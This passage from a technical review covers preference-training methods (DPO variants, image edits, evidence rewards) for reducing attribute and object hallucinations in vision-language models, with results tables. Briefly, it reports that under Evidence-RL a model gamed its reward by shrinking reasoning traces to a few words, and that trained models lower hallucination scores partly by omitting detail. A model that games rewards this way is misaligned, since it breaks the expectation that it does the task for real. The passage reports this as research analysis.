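If an editor changes a white plastic mug to ceramic and also turns it blue, the model can get the pair right from the colour alone. If the editor makes a mug orange by tinting the whole photograph, the result may look like a white mug under an orange lamp. Material edits are harder because they have to change some of the highlights on the mug without changing the lamp that causes them.

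Recent pipelines write many of these rules into their prompts. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) limits each edit to one object or attribute and requires that it make the new answer clearly true and the old one clearly false. It also rules out details too small to see, and tells the editor to keep the original material and style. Keeping the material suits a colour edit, but a prompt for a material edit would have to keep the colour instead.

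The style of an edited picture can also reveal that it was edited. If every ceramic mug in the training set came from an image editor and every plastic one from a camera, the model could learn to tell them apart by the editor's traces. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) deals with this by also redrawing the unaltered photographs with the image model that made the edits. Developers could also turn some plastic mugs into ceramic ones and some ceramic mugs into plastic ones.

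The share of edits that succeed depends heavily on the task and the check. *Distill the Visual Evidence* counts 4,396 of 5,079 edits (87%) as successful. *In-Context Learning Can Help* accepted only 36% of its edits to the number of objects and 51% of those to an object's direction. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used one of the stricter checks. A VLM answered the original question from the edited picture without seeing the intended answer, and the team kept the picture only if the two answers matched. People then reviewed the edits. Such a blind check still depends on how well the VLM reads the picture, so it could reject a good edit of a ceramic mug or accept a bad one.

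### Training on edited attributes

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, built one of the few image-side datasets that consist largely of attribute edits. They started from about 21,400 existing preference pairs. A VLM looked for a false detail in each rejected answer and wrote an instruction for editing the image to make that detail true. If it found no suitable detail, it took a true one from the chosen answer and wrote an instruction to make it false. An image editor then carried out the instruction.

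The VLM also rewrote the chosen answer to fit the edited picture, changing as few words as possible. Finally, it checked the edit and the new answer, but it may have missed its own mistakes because it had also planned the edits. This process produced 19,453 edited samples, of which 10,632 changed an attribute, 7,993 changed whether an object was present, and 828 changed a relation.

Their training method, called IC-VCO, responds to a mathematical objection to the image-side loss. In the derivation of DPO, the normalising term $Z$ cancels because both answers belong to the same input. With two images there are two inputs, so the difference between the rewards is

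$$r(I_w, y) - r(I_l, y) = \beta\,[\rho(y \mid I_w) - \rho(y \mid I_l)] + \beta \log \frac{Z(I_w)}{Z(I_l)}$$

The image-side loss leaves out the last term. Deng and colleagues argue that this shifts the comparison by an unknown amount that varies between training samples.

They are right that the loss doesn't follow from the original derivation, but this doesn't make it harmful. Preferences between answers to the same input determine the reward only up to a constant for each input. If developers simply define the reward as $\beta\rho$, then

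$$Z(I) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I)\, e^{\rho(y \mid I)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid I) = 1$$

for every image, and the extra term vanishes. What remains is an assumption that rewards defined this way are comparable between images.

Training only on image comparisons gave an average score 1.97 points lower than training only on answer comparisons when the second image was generated from scratch, and 0.56 points lower when it was an edit. The missing term may not be the cause of these lower scores, because the two losses also compare different things.

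IC-VCO puts both pictures in one input and adds "respond based on the first image" or "respond based on the second image" to the prompt. Ordinary DPO then compares two answers to the same input, so the normalizing term $Z$ cancels. In the mug example, the correct answer changes from "plastic" to "ceramic" when the prompt specifies the other picture.

People usually show a model one picture at a time, so IC-VCO also applies ordinary DPO to single pictures. For the edited samples, this DPO loss counts only the words that differ between the answers. Another term moves the single-picture preference closer to the two-picture one, but only when the two-picture preference is correct and more confident. IC-VCO also keeps the anchor from mDPO.

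Deng and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision. They report accuracy on AMBER's attribute questions, which include number and action:

| Training | Interleave, generated images | Interleave, edited images | OneVision, generated images | OneVision, edited images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| DPO | 76.9% | 78.2% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
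| mDPO | 80.3% | 80.3% | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| IC-VCO | 81.8% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 88.0% |

IC-VCO scored highest in every column, though on OneVision with generated images it beat plain DPO by less than 0.1 points. The benefit of editing images is less clear. For Interleave, edited images helped DPO and made almost no difference to mDPO. For OneVision, all five comparison methods scored one to two points lower on attributes with edited images than with generated ones, even though more than half of the edits concerned attributes. Their average scores across all five benchmarks still rose.

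The gains over the untrained models also include the effect of supervised fine-tuning done before the preference training. The table gives only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models accepted fewer false attributes or denied fewer true ones.

The ablations used Interleave and edited images. Removing the anchor, a less novel part of the method that keeps the true answer from becoming less likely, lowered attribute accuracy from 82.2% to 77.8%, below the untrained model. Removing the term that links the two kinds of preference lowered it only to 82.0%, and removing either the single-picture training or the restriction to changed words raised it slightly, to 82.4%. The anchor therefore seems to have mattered more for attributes than the finer details of the comparison, which fits the earlier finding that training on near-identical pairs can make both answers less likely.

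Accuracy on AMBER's relation questions fell from 74.5% before training to 70.5% after IC-VCO with edited images. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model did worse on relations because so few edits concerned them. If so, training on colour edits alone may barely improve the model's accuracy on materials, or may even reduce it.

Cui and colleagues use both the row and the column comparisons. For each question they take the original picture and one or more edits, score every answer with every picture, and train the model to pick the right answer for each picture and the right picture for each answer. The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

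$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{T_j}\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid I_i, q)$$

where $a_j$ is the answer that fits picture $j$ and $T_j$ is its length in tokens. The loss for picking the right picture is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{col}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log \frac{\exp(S_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. This is a direct classification loss with no reference model, so the objection about normalising terms doesn't apply. A supervised term also keeps the matching answers likely.

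The method used 28,960 approved edits across 22 kinds of question, including colour. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 7.3 points on HallusionBench and 11.3 points on MMVP, which requires correct answers for both pictures in a pair. These are large gains for a recent model, but neither benchmark measures only attributes.

### Removing an object but keeping the scene

Some objects appear together so often that a scene can suggest one that isn't there. *HII-DPO* uses this scene co-occurrence to build its altered images. A detector finds an object in a photograph, such as the sink in a bathroom, and software masks it, leaving the rest of the room in place. This repeats until the detector no longer finds the sink. The model being trained then describes the masked picture ten times, and the researchers keep the picture if at least five descriptions mention a sink.

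The main method applies ordinary DPO to sentence pairs like those described earlier, but about the masked picture. It doesn't use the image-side loss, so it never compares the masked picture with the original. The model could therefore learn to mention fewer sinks in all pictures, although the pairs also include accurate sentences about the objects that remain.

Training with altered images cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained a hallucinated object from 52.7% to 4.0% on Object HalBench. The share fell only to 9.3% when the researchers masked random objects instead of those the model tended to invent, to 9.2% when they masked each object once without checking for remnants, and to 12.5% when they compared whole descriptions instead of single sentences.

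The researchers also made a benchmark of about 800 masked pictures for which several models had all hallucinated the missing object. LLaVA mentioned that object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training and 18.8% after. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, answered "yes" only 3.6% of the time when asked directly whether the object was visible, but mentioned it in 47.0% of its descriptions. Training lowered these rates to 2.2% and 17.4%. The starting rates for descriptions are high partly because the researchers selected pictures that had already led models to hallucinate.

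Masking an object also differs from showing a scene without it. A blank patch in a photo of a bathroom may hide a sink, so the image neither supports nor contradicts the claim that a sink is there. The patch itself is also a cue that ordinary photographs lack.

In a separate experiment, the researchers did use the image-side loss, with the original as the chosen image and the masked version as the rejected one. Adding these pairs to an existing training set lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 5.5% to 1.5%, but accuracy on VQAv2, a general visual question test, fell from 78.4% to 77.0%. The paper attributes this drop to the loss making an entire long description less likely for the masked picture, even though most of the description remains true after one object disappears. For attributes, developers can avoid this problem by pairing a one-detail edit with an answer that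 states only that detail, such as "The mug is plastic."

All of these experiments concern objects from a list of 80 types. The equivalent for materials would keep the mug's shape and the breakfast table, which together suggest ceramic, but make the mug's surface visibly plastic.

### Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

*Evidence-RL* (2026) uses altered images without preference pairs. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Rewarding only correctness also rewards lucky guesses, so *Evidence-RL* adds a measure of whether the answer depends on the relevant part of the image.

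For each answer $y$, the method takes a region $\Omega$ that probably contains the evidence, such as the box around the mug. It replaces the visual tokens in that region with the average of neighbouring tokens and measures how much the answer's log-probability drops:

$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I_{\setminus\Omega}, q)$$

It does the same for three other regions of equal area. If $\mu$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of those three drops, the evidence margin is

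$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{s(\Omega_{\text{evidence}}) - \mu}{\sigma_s + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The margin is positive if the answer depends more on the mug than on other parts of the picture. The reward combines it with a score for correctness:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\Big) + 0.1\,m$$

If $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1, the answer earns 0.90 for a margin of 0.2, 0.50 for a margin of zero, and 0.10 for a margin of −0.2. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.1 from its margin.

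The regions come from existing object labels, so nobody has to mark the evidence for each question. The margin depends on the choice of region, averaging 0.268 with the labelled boxes and 0.015 with boxes around random objects.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average across nine benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 67.1%. Its score on FREAK, which includes pictures that contradict expectations, such as a rolling pin with one handle, rose from 12.2% to 26.4%. Three other models' averages rose by 1.3, 4.6 and 11.3 points.

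The largest of these gains, for Qwen3.5-9B, may come partly from fixing something other than visual grounding, such as the format of its answers. Before training, the model scored 47.2% on HallusionBench, far below the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 68.6%. In the main controlled comparison, it averaged 73.8% with the evidence reward and 61.2% with a reward for correctness alone. But the correctness-only version also fell from 66.2% to 36.0% on MMMU, which the lack of visual evidence in the reward doesn't readily explain.

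The researchers also tried measuring the margin over the whole reasoning trace instead of the final answer. The model earned higher rewards by shortening its traces to a few words that named visible objects. On counting questions, the traces averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 when the reward used only the final answer. The average benchmark gain was also slightly smaller than with the final-answer reward.

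About 43% of the training questions concerned attributes, but none of the nine benchmarks scores attributes separately. The method also has a weakness when the attribute is a material. Replacing the mug's region removes its shape as well as its surface. A model that outputs "ceramic" for any mug will also become less confident when the mug disappears, so it can reach a high margin without using the surface at all. If the mug really is ceramic, the model gets nearly the full reward for this habit.

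*Evidence-RL* mentions changing a single attribute in an image as a possible extension. To test the material of a ceramic mug, for example, the altered image would have to keep the mug and change only its surface. The reward could then depend on how much the probability of "ceramic" falls when the same mug is visibly plastic.

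## Using the model's own mistakes as rejected answers

Suppose a developer asks a model 16 times what the plastic mug is made of, and it answers "ceramic" eleven times, "plastic" three times and "glass" twice. The training has to correct the "ceramic" and "glass" answers. An editor who never sees these answers might choose "granite" as the false material. The model would almost never write "granite", like "denim" in the earlier example, so training against it corrects little.

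Researchers call an answer on-policy if the model in training is reasonably likely to write it, and off-policy otherwise. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that this property explains much of the difference between DPO datasets. When an editor creates rejected answers by adding errors to correct ones, training doesn't target the model's own hallucinations and does little to make them less likely. They retested LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on POVID's pairs, whose errors came from GPT-4V. On AMBER, 34.3% of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 34.7% before training and 16.2% after training on RLAIF-V, for which the model writes both answers and another model picks the better one.

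The two methods also differ in other ways, and the size of the gap is uncertain. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* reports a clear improvement for POVID, from 36.8% to 28.7%, though RLAIF-V did much better, at 15.8%.

### Why DPO struggles with unlikely answers

The chosen answer can be off-policy too. The exact solution behind DPO scales the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the true answer has a reward one unit higher than every other answer, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A true answer that starts with a probability of 1% ends at 99.6%, but one that starts at one in a million ends at 2.2%.

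Yang and colleagues go further, arguing that DPO can never teach an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, because any policy that writes it has an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. But language models don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice very unlikely answers are hard to learn rather than impossible.

The training signal can also fade too early. Suppose a corrected description contains ten words that the model gives a probability of 0.001 each. When training has raised each probability to 0.022, the model still won't write those words often, but the description's log-ratio has grown by 31. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight $\sigma(-u)$ on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.04, even if the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed. One-word pairs avoid this, as the earlier mug example showed.

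The problem is therefore worst for long descriptions that another model has rewritten. It hardly affects a short answer like "The mug is plastic" if the model being trained already gives that answer a probability of 0.2, regardless of who wrote it. A one-word edit can be on-policy if the editor picks a word the model might use.

### Correcting the model's own answers

In OPA-DPO, Yang and colleagues keep the model's mistakes as rejected answers and make the corrections easier to learn. They sampled LLaVA-1.5's answers to 4,800 prompts about images. GPT-4V then checked each answer sentence by sentence against the image and a reference answer, and corrected it with as few changes as possible.

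Before preference training, they fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers and the reference answers. The fine-tuned model became the new reference model for DPO, so the corrections were no longer off-policy. They then ran DPO with the model's original answers as the rejected ones. The loss also included an image-side comparison, in which the rejected image had 30% of its pixels masked, and an anchor like the one in *mDPO*.

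The table shows the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object. "DPO only" leaves out the fine-tuning step.

| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Both | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

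Combining the two steps gave roughly half the rate of either step alone. Yang and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO alone barely changed them, while the full method raised them considerably, as the theory predicts.

However, the fine-tuning step used a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO step, so part of its benefit may come from additional training. HSA-DPO, an earlier method that also trains on corrected answers but has no such step, has a published result of 13.4% on AMBER for the 13-billion-parameter model. This is close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%, though HSA-DPO used more examples (8,000). Making the model more likely to produce the corrections before DPO begins seems to help it learn from fewer examples, but it isn't the only way to get a low rate. Yang and colleagues report no separate scores for attributes.

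### Collecting mistakes while the model trains

A model's mistakes change during training. Once it has stopped calling a mug ceramic, it may start calling it glass, but the rejected answer in a fixed dataset will still be "ceramic". *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds new pairs throughout training.

For each question, the current model writes 16 answers. A text-only language model compares them with a reference answer and scores each from 0 to 10. In each pair, the chosen answer must score at least 6 and the rejected answer at most 4, and the two scores must differ by more than twice the standard deviation of all 16. If every answer is poor, the reference answer becomes the chosen one. Another prompt turns the rejected answer into an image description, and an image generator draws it. For example, if the model wrongly called a mug ceramic, the generator would draw a ceramic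 mug as the rejected image.

Liu and colleagues combine the improvements on five benchmarks into one index, scaled so that their 7-billion-parameter model scores 10 after two passes over the data. Models trained on pairs collected during training scored at least four points higher than those trained on pairs sampled from the same model beforehand, both with plain DPO and with their own loss. Since both sets contained the model's own mistakes, this suggests that such mistakes become less useful as the model changes during training.

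The study also compared three kinds of rejected image. The model scored 10.9 on the index when trained with images based on its current mistakes, 9.8 with random crops, and 9.2 with images based on errors that a language model had invented. This is the study's closest comparison between real and invented mistakes. Real mistakes did better, but the margin is small given that each score comes from a single training run.

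The text-only judge is poorly suited to checking physical attributes. If the reference answer mentions only "a mug on a desk", the judge can't tell whether "plastic" or "ceramic" is right. The judge is also instructed not to give very high marks to answers much more detailed than the reference, so a true statement about the material could lower an answer's score. The index includes AMBER's yes/no questions, but Liu and colleagues don't report attribute results separately. Training took about 17 hours on seven GPUs, and sampling the answers was one of the slowest steps.

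### Changing what the model sees

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets a better and a worse answer from the model without using a judge, by showing the model a better and a worse view of the same image.

One kind of pair uses the image region the model attends to most. The model generates the chosen answer from the image plus an enlarged crop of that region, and the rejected answer from the image with the region partly erased. In the other kind, the chosen answer comes from the clean image and the rejected one from a noisy image, with contrastive decoding to strengthen the difference. A filter removes pairs with clumsy wording and those whose two answers differ too much or too little in probability.

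This procedure doesn't check whether the chosen answer is true. A model that mistakes a plastic mug for ceramic may make the same mistake even with the crop, and it may happen to guess "plastic" from the erased image. The noise pairs carry another risk because DPO scores both answers with the noisy image as input. If the noise hides the texture that distinguishes plastic from ceramic, training rewards the model for naming a material that the image no longer shows.

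The study does report attribute scores. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on AMBER's attribute questions and the share of its descriptions that contain a hallucinated object. V-DPO is a vision-guided variant of DPO.

| Training | Source of the pairs | Attribute F1 | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 64.1 | 36.4% |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 corrections | 66.1 | 30.9% |
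| P²-DPO | The model itself | 71.7 | 26.7% |
| DPO | Human corrections | 72.6 | 34.5% |
| V-DPO | Human corrections | 73.7 | 27.3% |
| V-DPO | AI-made edits | 76.1 | 30.5% |

P²-DPO had the lowest hallucination rate in descriptions, but V-DPO had the best attribute score when trained on AI-made pairs, which are created by replacing an element of the answer and editing the image to match. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, P²-DPO lowered the attribute score from 83.8 to 83.4, while DPO on human corrections lowered it to 82.5. These results are no evidence that sampled mistakes work better than edited ones for attributes, although the methods differ in their losses as well as their data.

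Much of P²-DPO's lead in descriptions may also come from an additional term in its loss, which rewards the model when the enlarged crop makes the chosen answer more likely than the erased image does. Without this term, the hallucination rate was 33.1%, slightly below the 34.5% for plain DPO on human corrections. The comparison is rough, because the full method's rate is 26.7% in one of the paper's tables and 29.3% in another.

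Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly the original model favoured the chosen answers. The average was −58.5 for the human corrections, 12.4 for the crop pairs and 45.6 for the noise pairs. They take the negative value as a sign that the human corrections are hard to learn. But if the model already prefers the chosen answer in most crop pairs, those pairs may be easy to learn partly because they correct fewer mistakes.

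### Giving the model a visual cue

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis* introduces ViPSy, which gives the model a written cue. The model first describes an image eight times, and an image generator makes a new picture from each description. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares the new pictures with the original and lists the content they share. With this list as a cue, the model writes eight more descriptions of the original, and the judge picks the best and the worst as the chosen and rejected answers. The cue isn't part of the input during DPO, so the model has to learn to write the better description without it.

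Training on 7,000 such pairs reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination from 36.8% to 9.6%. In the same comparison, OPA-DPO reached 13.7%, and the best method based on edited answers reached 20.4%.

The strongest evidence for using the model's own answers comes from a test that kept the cues the same and changed only which model wrote the descriptions. Each score is the average of five hallucination measures, and lower is better.

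| Source of the descriptions | Average hallucination score |
|---|---:|
| No training | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, with cue | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, with cue | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with cue | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself, with cue | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself, without cue | 7.1 |

LLaVA learned far more from its own descriptions than from those of stronger models, and which model wrote the descriptions mattered more than the cue. This could be because the stronger models' wording was off-policy, as Yang and colleagues would predict. It could also be because even the worst of eight descriptions by GPT-5 mini may contain few errors, or none of the errors that LLaVA tends to make. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but both are reasons to sample rejected answers from the model being trained.

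Newer models gained much less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average fell from 9.5 to 8.2 and InternVL3.5-8B's from 8.7 to 6.8. The cue is also mostly objects, and the study has no attribute score. If all eight of the model's first descriptions call the mug ceramic, the image generator will draw eight ceramic mugs, and only the judge's comparison with the original can reveal the mistake.

### Deciding which answer is wrong

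Changing "plastic" to "ceramic" in a correct answer makes it false, so the editor knows which answer to reject. People who checked VaPR's edited answers accepted 97% of them. When the answers are sampled from the model instead, someone has to find the mistake, and both answers may be wrong, for example if the model calls a plastic cup "ceramic" in one and "porcelain" in the other.

Automated judges also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues publish an example of GPT-4V feedback that contains hallucinations. In the ViPSy study, two other judges agreed with the main one on 98.4% and 95.8% of its choices, but judges that share a visual weakness can agree and still be wrong. The kind of mistake matters as much as the number. If a judge mislabels a random 10% of the mug pairs, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones nine to one. But if it mistakes every glossy plastic mug for ceramic, all the labels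 for those mugs are wrong and training reinforces the error.

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) checked the 8,386 preference pairs released with HSA-DPO. They showed each pair and its image to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, and kept the pair if either model approved it. For pairs that both models rejected, LLaVA-1.5-7B tried to repair the chosen answer, and GPT-4.1 mini checked the repairs. They ran the procedure once with instructions alone and once with two worked examples added to the judges' prompts.

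| | Instructions only | With two examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairs rejected | 568 (6.8%) | 1,254 (15.0%) |
| Repairs attempted | 473 | 1,063 |
| Repairs approved | 244 | 746 |
| Pairs in the final set | 8,062 | 7,878 |

Giving the judges two short examples more than doubled the number of pairs they rejected, so neither the count before nor the count after is a reliable estimate of how many labels were wrong. Nobody checked the verdicts by hand. In one of the examples, the rejected answer wrongly calls an umbrella red, and the approved answer says only "an umbrella", without giving the right colour. A judge that follows this example will accept corrections that remove an attribute, and a model trained on those corrections may learn to leave colours out.

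### Weighting mistakes by severity

Some researchers want training to push harder against serious mistakes. Alqahtani and colleagues give each rejected answer a severity $\bar{S}$ between 0 and 1, based on labels of minor, moderate and major, and subtract a margin inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda \bar{S}]\big)$$

A more severe mistake requires a larger gap between the two log-ratios to reach the same loss. But with the paper's settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the margin changes the quantity inside $\sigma$ by at most 0.05. At the start of training, a major mistake gets a weight of 0.512 and a minor one 0.504, a difference of less than 2%.

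They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B once with each method. HSA-DPO multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a severity score. The table again shows the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object.

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53.0% | 35.9% |
| Plain DPO, all pairs | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| HSA-DPO weighting, all pairs | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| Severity margin, pairs judged by instructions only | 36.0% | 25.5% |
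| Severity margin, pairs judged with two examples | 40.3% | 26.9% |

Neither way of using severity clearly improved on plain DPO. The best Object HalBench result is 1.7 points lower than plain DPO's, a difference of five descriptions if the benchmark has its usual 300. The set with more rejections and repairs did worst on both tests. Alqahtani and colleagues changed the pairs and the loss together, so a benefit from one could have offset harm from the other. On the hardest version of POPE, all the trained models with valid results had slightly lower F1 scores than the original model, about 83.9 compared with 84.2.

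OPA-DPO also weights sentences by the severity of their errors. The published weights are 2.5 for a sentence without errors and 1.0 for one that is completely wrong. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' stated aim of concentrating training on the wrong parts of an answer. Removing these weights together with those for image-recognition errors raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AMBER rate from 11.6% to 12.6%. The weights therefore had a small benefit at most, and it's unclear which set provided it.

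Severity scales also tend to rate object errors as more serious than attribute errors. In OPA-DPO, the instructions to GPT-4V class a wrong object size as needing only minor changes, but a misidentified object as a substantial error. Calling a plastic mug "ceramic" would therefore probably rank as minor. Yet for someone about to put the mug in a microwave or drop it into a bag, a mistake about the material may matter more than an invented spoon. A developer who cares about physical attributes should set severity according to how the answer will be used, or weight all errors equally.

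### When to sample and when to edit

Sampling is most useful when developers don't know which mistakes a model makes, and in long descriptions, where another writer's style can dominate the comparison. But it only yields a pair of true and false answers if the model sometimes gets the attribute right and sometimes wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$ each time, the chance of getting at least one of each in $k$ independent answers is

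$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With 16 sampled answers, the chance that at least one names the mug's material correctly is 97% for a model that is right one time in five. It falls to 15% for a model that is right one time in a hundred, which most needs the correction. For such a model, a developer can use a sampled mistake as the rejected answer and change its one wrong word to make the chosen answer. The two answers then differ only in that word, and the rejected one is an error the model actually makes. If the model is still very unlikely to produce the correct word, the developer can fine-tune it briefly on the corrected answers before preference training, as in OPA-DPO.

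The same formula gives 15% for a model that is wrong only one time in a hundred. Sampling then takes a lot of compute for each mistake found, so developers may do better looking for photographs that cause errors than sampling more answers about ordinary ones.

Sampled mistakes also tend to be lopsided. Suppose a model calls 80% of plastic mugs ceramic and 5% of ceramic mugs plastic, and the dataset has equally many of each. About 94% of the mistakes then come from plastic mugs. If every mistake becomes a pair, the model can lower the DPO loss to about 0.22 by always favouring "plastic", without using the image. Edited pairs can restore the balance. For photographs of ceramic mugs that the model already describes correctly, the developer keeps the model's answer as the chosen one and changes "ceramic" to "plastic" to make the rejected one. The model rarely makes that mistake now, but it might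 start to if it trained only on its own errors.

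## What the training costs: omitted detail and too many denials

*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a photograph captioned "A cat sitting on a table near a lamp." The caption is true but leaves out most of what the photograph shows, including the lamp's ceramic base and the table's visible wood grain. It can't be wrong about materials it doesn't mention, so a test that counts only false claims gives it a perfect score.

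Suppose a model describes 100 photographs of mugs whose material is clearly visible. Before training, it names the right material in 60 descriptions, names a wrong one in 20, and omits the material in 20. After training, the counts are 27, 3 and 70. The error rate among descriptions that name a material falls from 25% to 10%, but coverage, the share of all descriptions that name a material, falls from 80% to 30%. The model could achieve this without getting better at recognizing materials, by naming one only when its confidence is very high.

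On yes/no questions, the equivalent of omitting detail is answering "no" more often. In the earlier example this left accuracy unchanged, but on an unbalanced test it can raise accuracy. Suppose a test asks about 100 true materials and 300 false ones. Before training, the model accepts 80 of the true materials and 90 of the false ones. Afterwards it accepts 60 and 40. Its false-positive rate falls from 30% to 13%, and its accuracy rises from 72.5% to 80% because most of the correct answers are "no". But the share of true materials it denies doubles from 20% to 40%, which the other two measures don't show. The models that shifted towards "no" after training on VaPR need to be checked for this. The adapter that rejected every material would deny 100% of the true ones.

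### Four trained models that name fewer objects

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured this loss of detail in four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, each trained on different preference data. Two, RLAIF-V and HA-DPO, use the data described earlier. CHAIR-DPO uses a reward based on the CHAIR score, and CSR uses the model's own scores adjusted with CLIP. Each model described the same 500 photographs. Recall in the table is the share of the photographs' labelled object types that the descriptions name.

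| Model | Object mentions that are false | Recall | Kinds of object per description | Words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four hallucinate less and name fewer objects. None of them had a significantly higher F1 score for objects.

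To find out how much of the improvement a model could get just by saying less, Lee made the untrained model stop earlier. At every step, the software added a constant to the logit of the token that ends the answer. Lee raised the constant until the untrained model's recall matched that of a trained one, then compared their hallucination rates. If $H_0$ is the untrained model's normal rate, $H_{\text{early}}$ its rate when it stops early and $H_{\text{trained}}$ the trained model's rate, the share of the gain that early stopping reproduces is

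$$s = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{early}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{trained}}}$$

For RLAIF-V, early stopping lowers the untrained model's rate from 14.4% to 7.7%, and training lowers it to 3.4%, so early stopping reproduces 61% of the gain ($s$). The share is 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 photographs, the three shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO's gain was small, and none of it clearly remained at equal recall. On AMBER, early stopping reproduced all of CSR's gain but only 20% of RLAIF-V's, because training had barely lowered RLAIF-V's coverage there.

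Early stopping works because false objects tend to appear late in a description. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that models often begin with a concise description and then add made-up details.

But the trained models don't stop early. RLAIF-V's descriptions average 93 words, against 52 for the untrained model at the same recall. They contain more text about fewer objects, which by itself improves the CHAIR score. If a description mentions a dog, a ball and a nonexistent bench once each, a third of its object mentions are false. If it mentions the dog three more times, only a sixth are false. Lee therefore also counted each kind of object once per description, and all four trained models still hallucinated less than the untrained one.

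Another test suggests that RLAIF-V did learn something about the images. Lee took the untrained model's descriptions and measured how training had changed the log-probability of each object word. RLAIF-V had lowered it by an average of 6.9 for false objects and 2.7 for real ones, a difference of 4.2. With an unrelated photograph as input, the difference shrank to 0.9, so most of it depended on the picture. For the other three models, the difference was at most 0.5 and was no larger with the right picture than with an unrelated one.

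### Bringing the missing objects back

Making the trained models write more recovers few of the lost objects. When Lee made the models less likely to end their answers, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR regained only 2% to 9% of their lost recall on the first photographs. About 95% of the added object mentions were of objects the answer had already named. For example, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a description that already covered the people and the cake.

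The untrained model's description of the same picture includes about half of the objects that these three models miss. To restore these objects, Lee finds those that appear only in the untrained model's description and keeps the ones to which that model gave a high enough probability. For each one, the software adds "There is also a [object] in the image" to the trained model's description. Lee set the probability threshold to bring recall back to the untrained level on the first 500 photographs, then tested it on the second 500. This table counts each kind of object once per description.

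| Model | Recall, before → after restoration | False objects, before → after restoration | Added objects that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% → 79.2% | 8.4% → 21.6% | 44.8% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% → 79.5% | 7.6% → 25.0% | 41.4% |
| CSR | 64.7% → 79.7% | 12.2% → 25.8% | 44.6% |
| Untrained | 80.1% | 26.9% | |

Restoration brings recall to within one point of the untrained model's, but more than half of the objects it adds are false. After it, RLAIF-V keeps 28% of its reduction in false objects, CHAIR-DPO 10% and CSR 7%. For the last two, the result is no better than stopping the untrained model slightly early.

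Recovering only part of the lost recall works better. With a stricter threshold, RLAIF-V reached 72.3% recall with 12.1% false objects, compared with 17.5% for the untrained model at the same recall. CHAIR-DPO also kept a clear advantage at this threshold. Checking the added objects against the image, which the method never does, would be an obvious improvement.

### Whether attributes disappear too

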